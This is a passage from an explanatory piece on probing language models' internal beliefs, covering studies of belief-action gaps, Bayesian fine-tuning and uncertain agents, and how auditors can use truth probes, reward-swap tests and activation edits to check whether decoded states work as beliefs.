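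| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Expected gain from knowing the exact state | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.49 | 2.09 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely, but those beliefs were less precise. The loss of precision may come more from the probes than from the model. On states outside their training data, the probes identified the correct square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% after. The inferred values were also weak, predicting 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Part of the gap between the model's beliefs and its moves may therefore be measurement error. Clearer evidence of a gap comes from three cases in which the model chose to walk into a wall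 but, when asked, correctly said that the wall blocked its way.

How a model learned can affect whether it uses its beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of Gemma-2 9B on a flight-booking task. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers, so it can gradually infer how the user weighs price, duration and other features. One copy had learned from the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, which are sometimes wrong, and the other from the user's actual choices.

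The first copy matched the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%. Probes recovered the ideal beliefs more accurately from the first copy, but they recovered a good deal from both. The researchers then fed each copy's decoded beliefs into an explicit formula for expected utility. The first copy's recommendations were about as accurate as its beliefs allowed, whereas the second copy did not use all the information in its beliefs. Transferring the first copy's belief activations into the second improved the second's recommendations, but not to the first's level.

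In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the agents write down their beliefs. In one task, an object is hidden under one of four cups. Before each action, the agent lists the cups that could still hide the object, then either lifts a cup or submits an answer. When the evidence was insufficient and the untrained models still listed several possible answers, they submitted one anyway on 3% to 68% of turns, depending on the model and task.

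The researchers then trained the agents with a reward computed from the exact probabilities. It penalised an agent for submitting while two cups were still possible, even if the guess was right. Afterwards, agents submitted on only 0.1% to 2.2% of such turns, but their lists were not consistently more accurate than before. The training had mainly strengthened the link between belief and action, so agents can get better at using their beliefs without those beliefs becoming more accurate.

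When an untrained agent lists cups 2 and 4 but submits cup 4, the list suggests that the agent isn't thinking wishfully, if the list reflects what it believes. To someone who sees only the answer, the agent looks wishful.

### What an auditor should do

An auditor can use a truth probe in the reward-swap test, which changes the model's goal and keeps the facts the same. The auditor fits the probe on cases where the model has no stake, then leaves it unchanged. For a language model, the statements used to fit the probe should include negated sentences, welcome truths and unwelcome truths. If a probe can't find the chance of red when neither colour is rewarded, the model may store only values.

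Changing the goal through a prompt is quick, but telling the model to hope for red may also serve as a hint that red is likely, or make the model play a hopeful character. Training two copies of the model on opposite rewards avoids the hint. With either method, the auditor needs the reward-swap test's controls for unrelated shifts in the activations and for chance differences.

**Changing the decoded state can help show whether it works as a belief.** Suppose the auditor adds the probe's direction to the activations until the model's decoded chance of winning the gamble rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If the decoded state works as a belief, the model should value bets on a win more and bets on a loss less. If the edit instead increases the model's preference for gambling, it should value both kinds of bet more. The table shows the value of each bet, compared with a safe payment of 1.

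| Edit | Bet that pays 4 on a win | Bet that pays 1.3 on a loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40, decline | 1.17, accept |
| Chance of a win raised to 0.3 | 1.20, accept | 0.91, decline |
| Liking for any bet raised by 0.7 | 1.10, accept | 1.87, accept |

A failed edit to a model's activations is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information being edited. The model may store the same information in several places, and a strong edit may push it into states that never occur naturally. Okcu and colleagues found that replacing part of a model's written reasoning changed its moves, but that editing its activations gave only limited control. Tsvilodub and colleagues could shift a model's recommendations by injecting a belief about the user, but no single layer or word accounted for the effect. Gilg and colleagues' direction predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's but did not steer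 Qwen's.

An auditor can compare the belief a probe decodes with the belief the model's choices imply. The auditor offers the model bets with many different prizes and infers from its choices the probability it acts on, much as the theorems on goal-conditioned agents recover a world model from a policy. If the probe reads 0.1 for a good outcome and the choices imply 0.3, the model may have accurate information that it doesn't use, or it may lean towards good outcomes when it chooses. If the probe reads 0.3 and the choices imply 0.1, another part of the network may be correcting an optimistic bias in the decoded belief, as the classifier does in Eysenbach and colleagues' method.

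This comparison assumes that the model tries to win the prizes it is offered. A language model that has only read about a prize may not care about it. Also, as with any inference from choices, a preference for risk can look the same as a biased belief.

All of these checks work best when the auditor knows the facts or the odds. Herrmann and Levinstein note that contested claims, such as whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050, are unsuitable for testing a probe because nobody can label them true or false. A probe that has passed every check on coloured balls and capital cities may still misread a model's beliefs about such claims, where evidence also does the least to restrain wishful forecasts.
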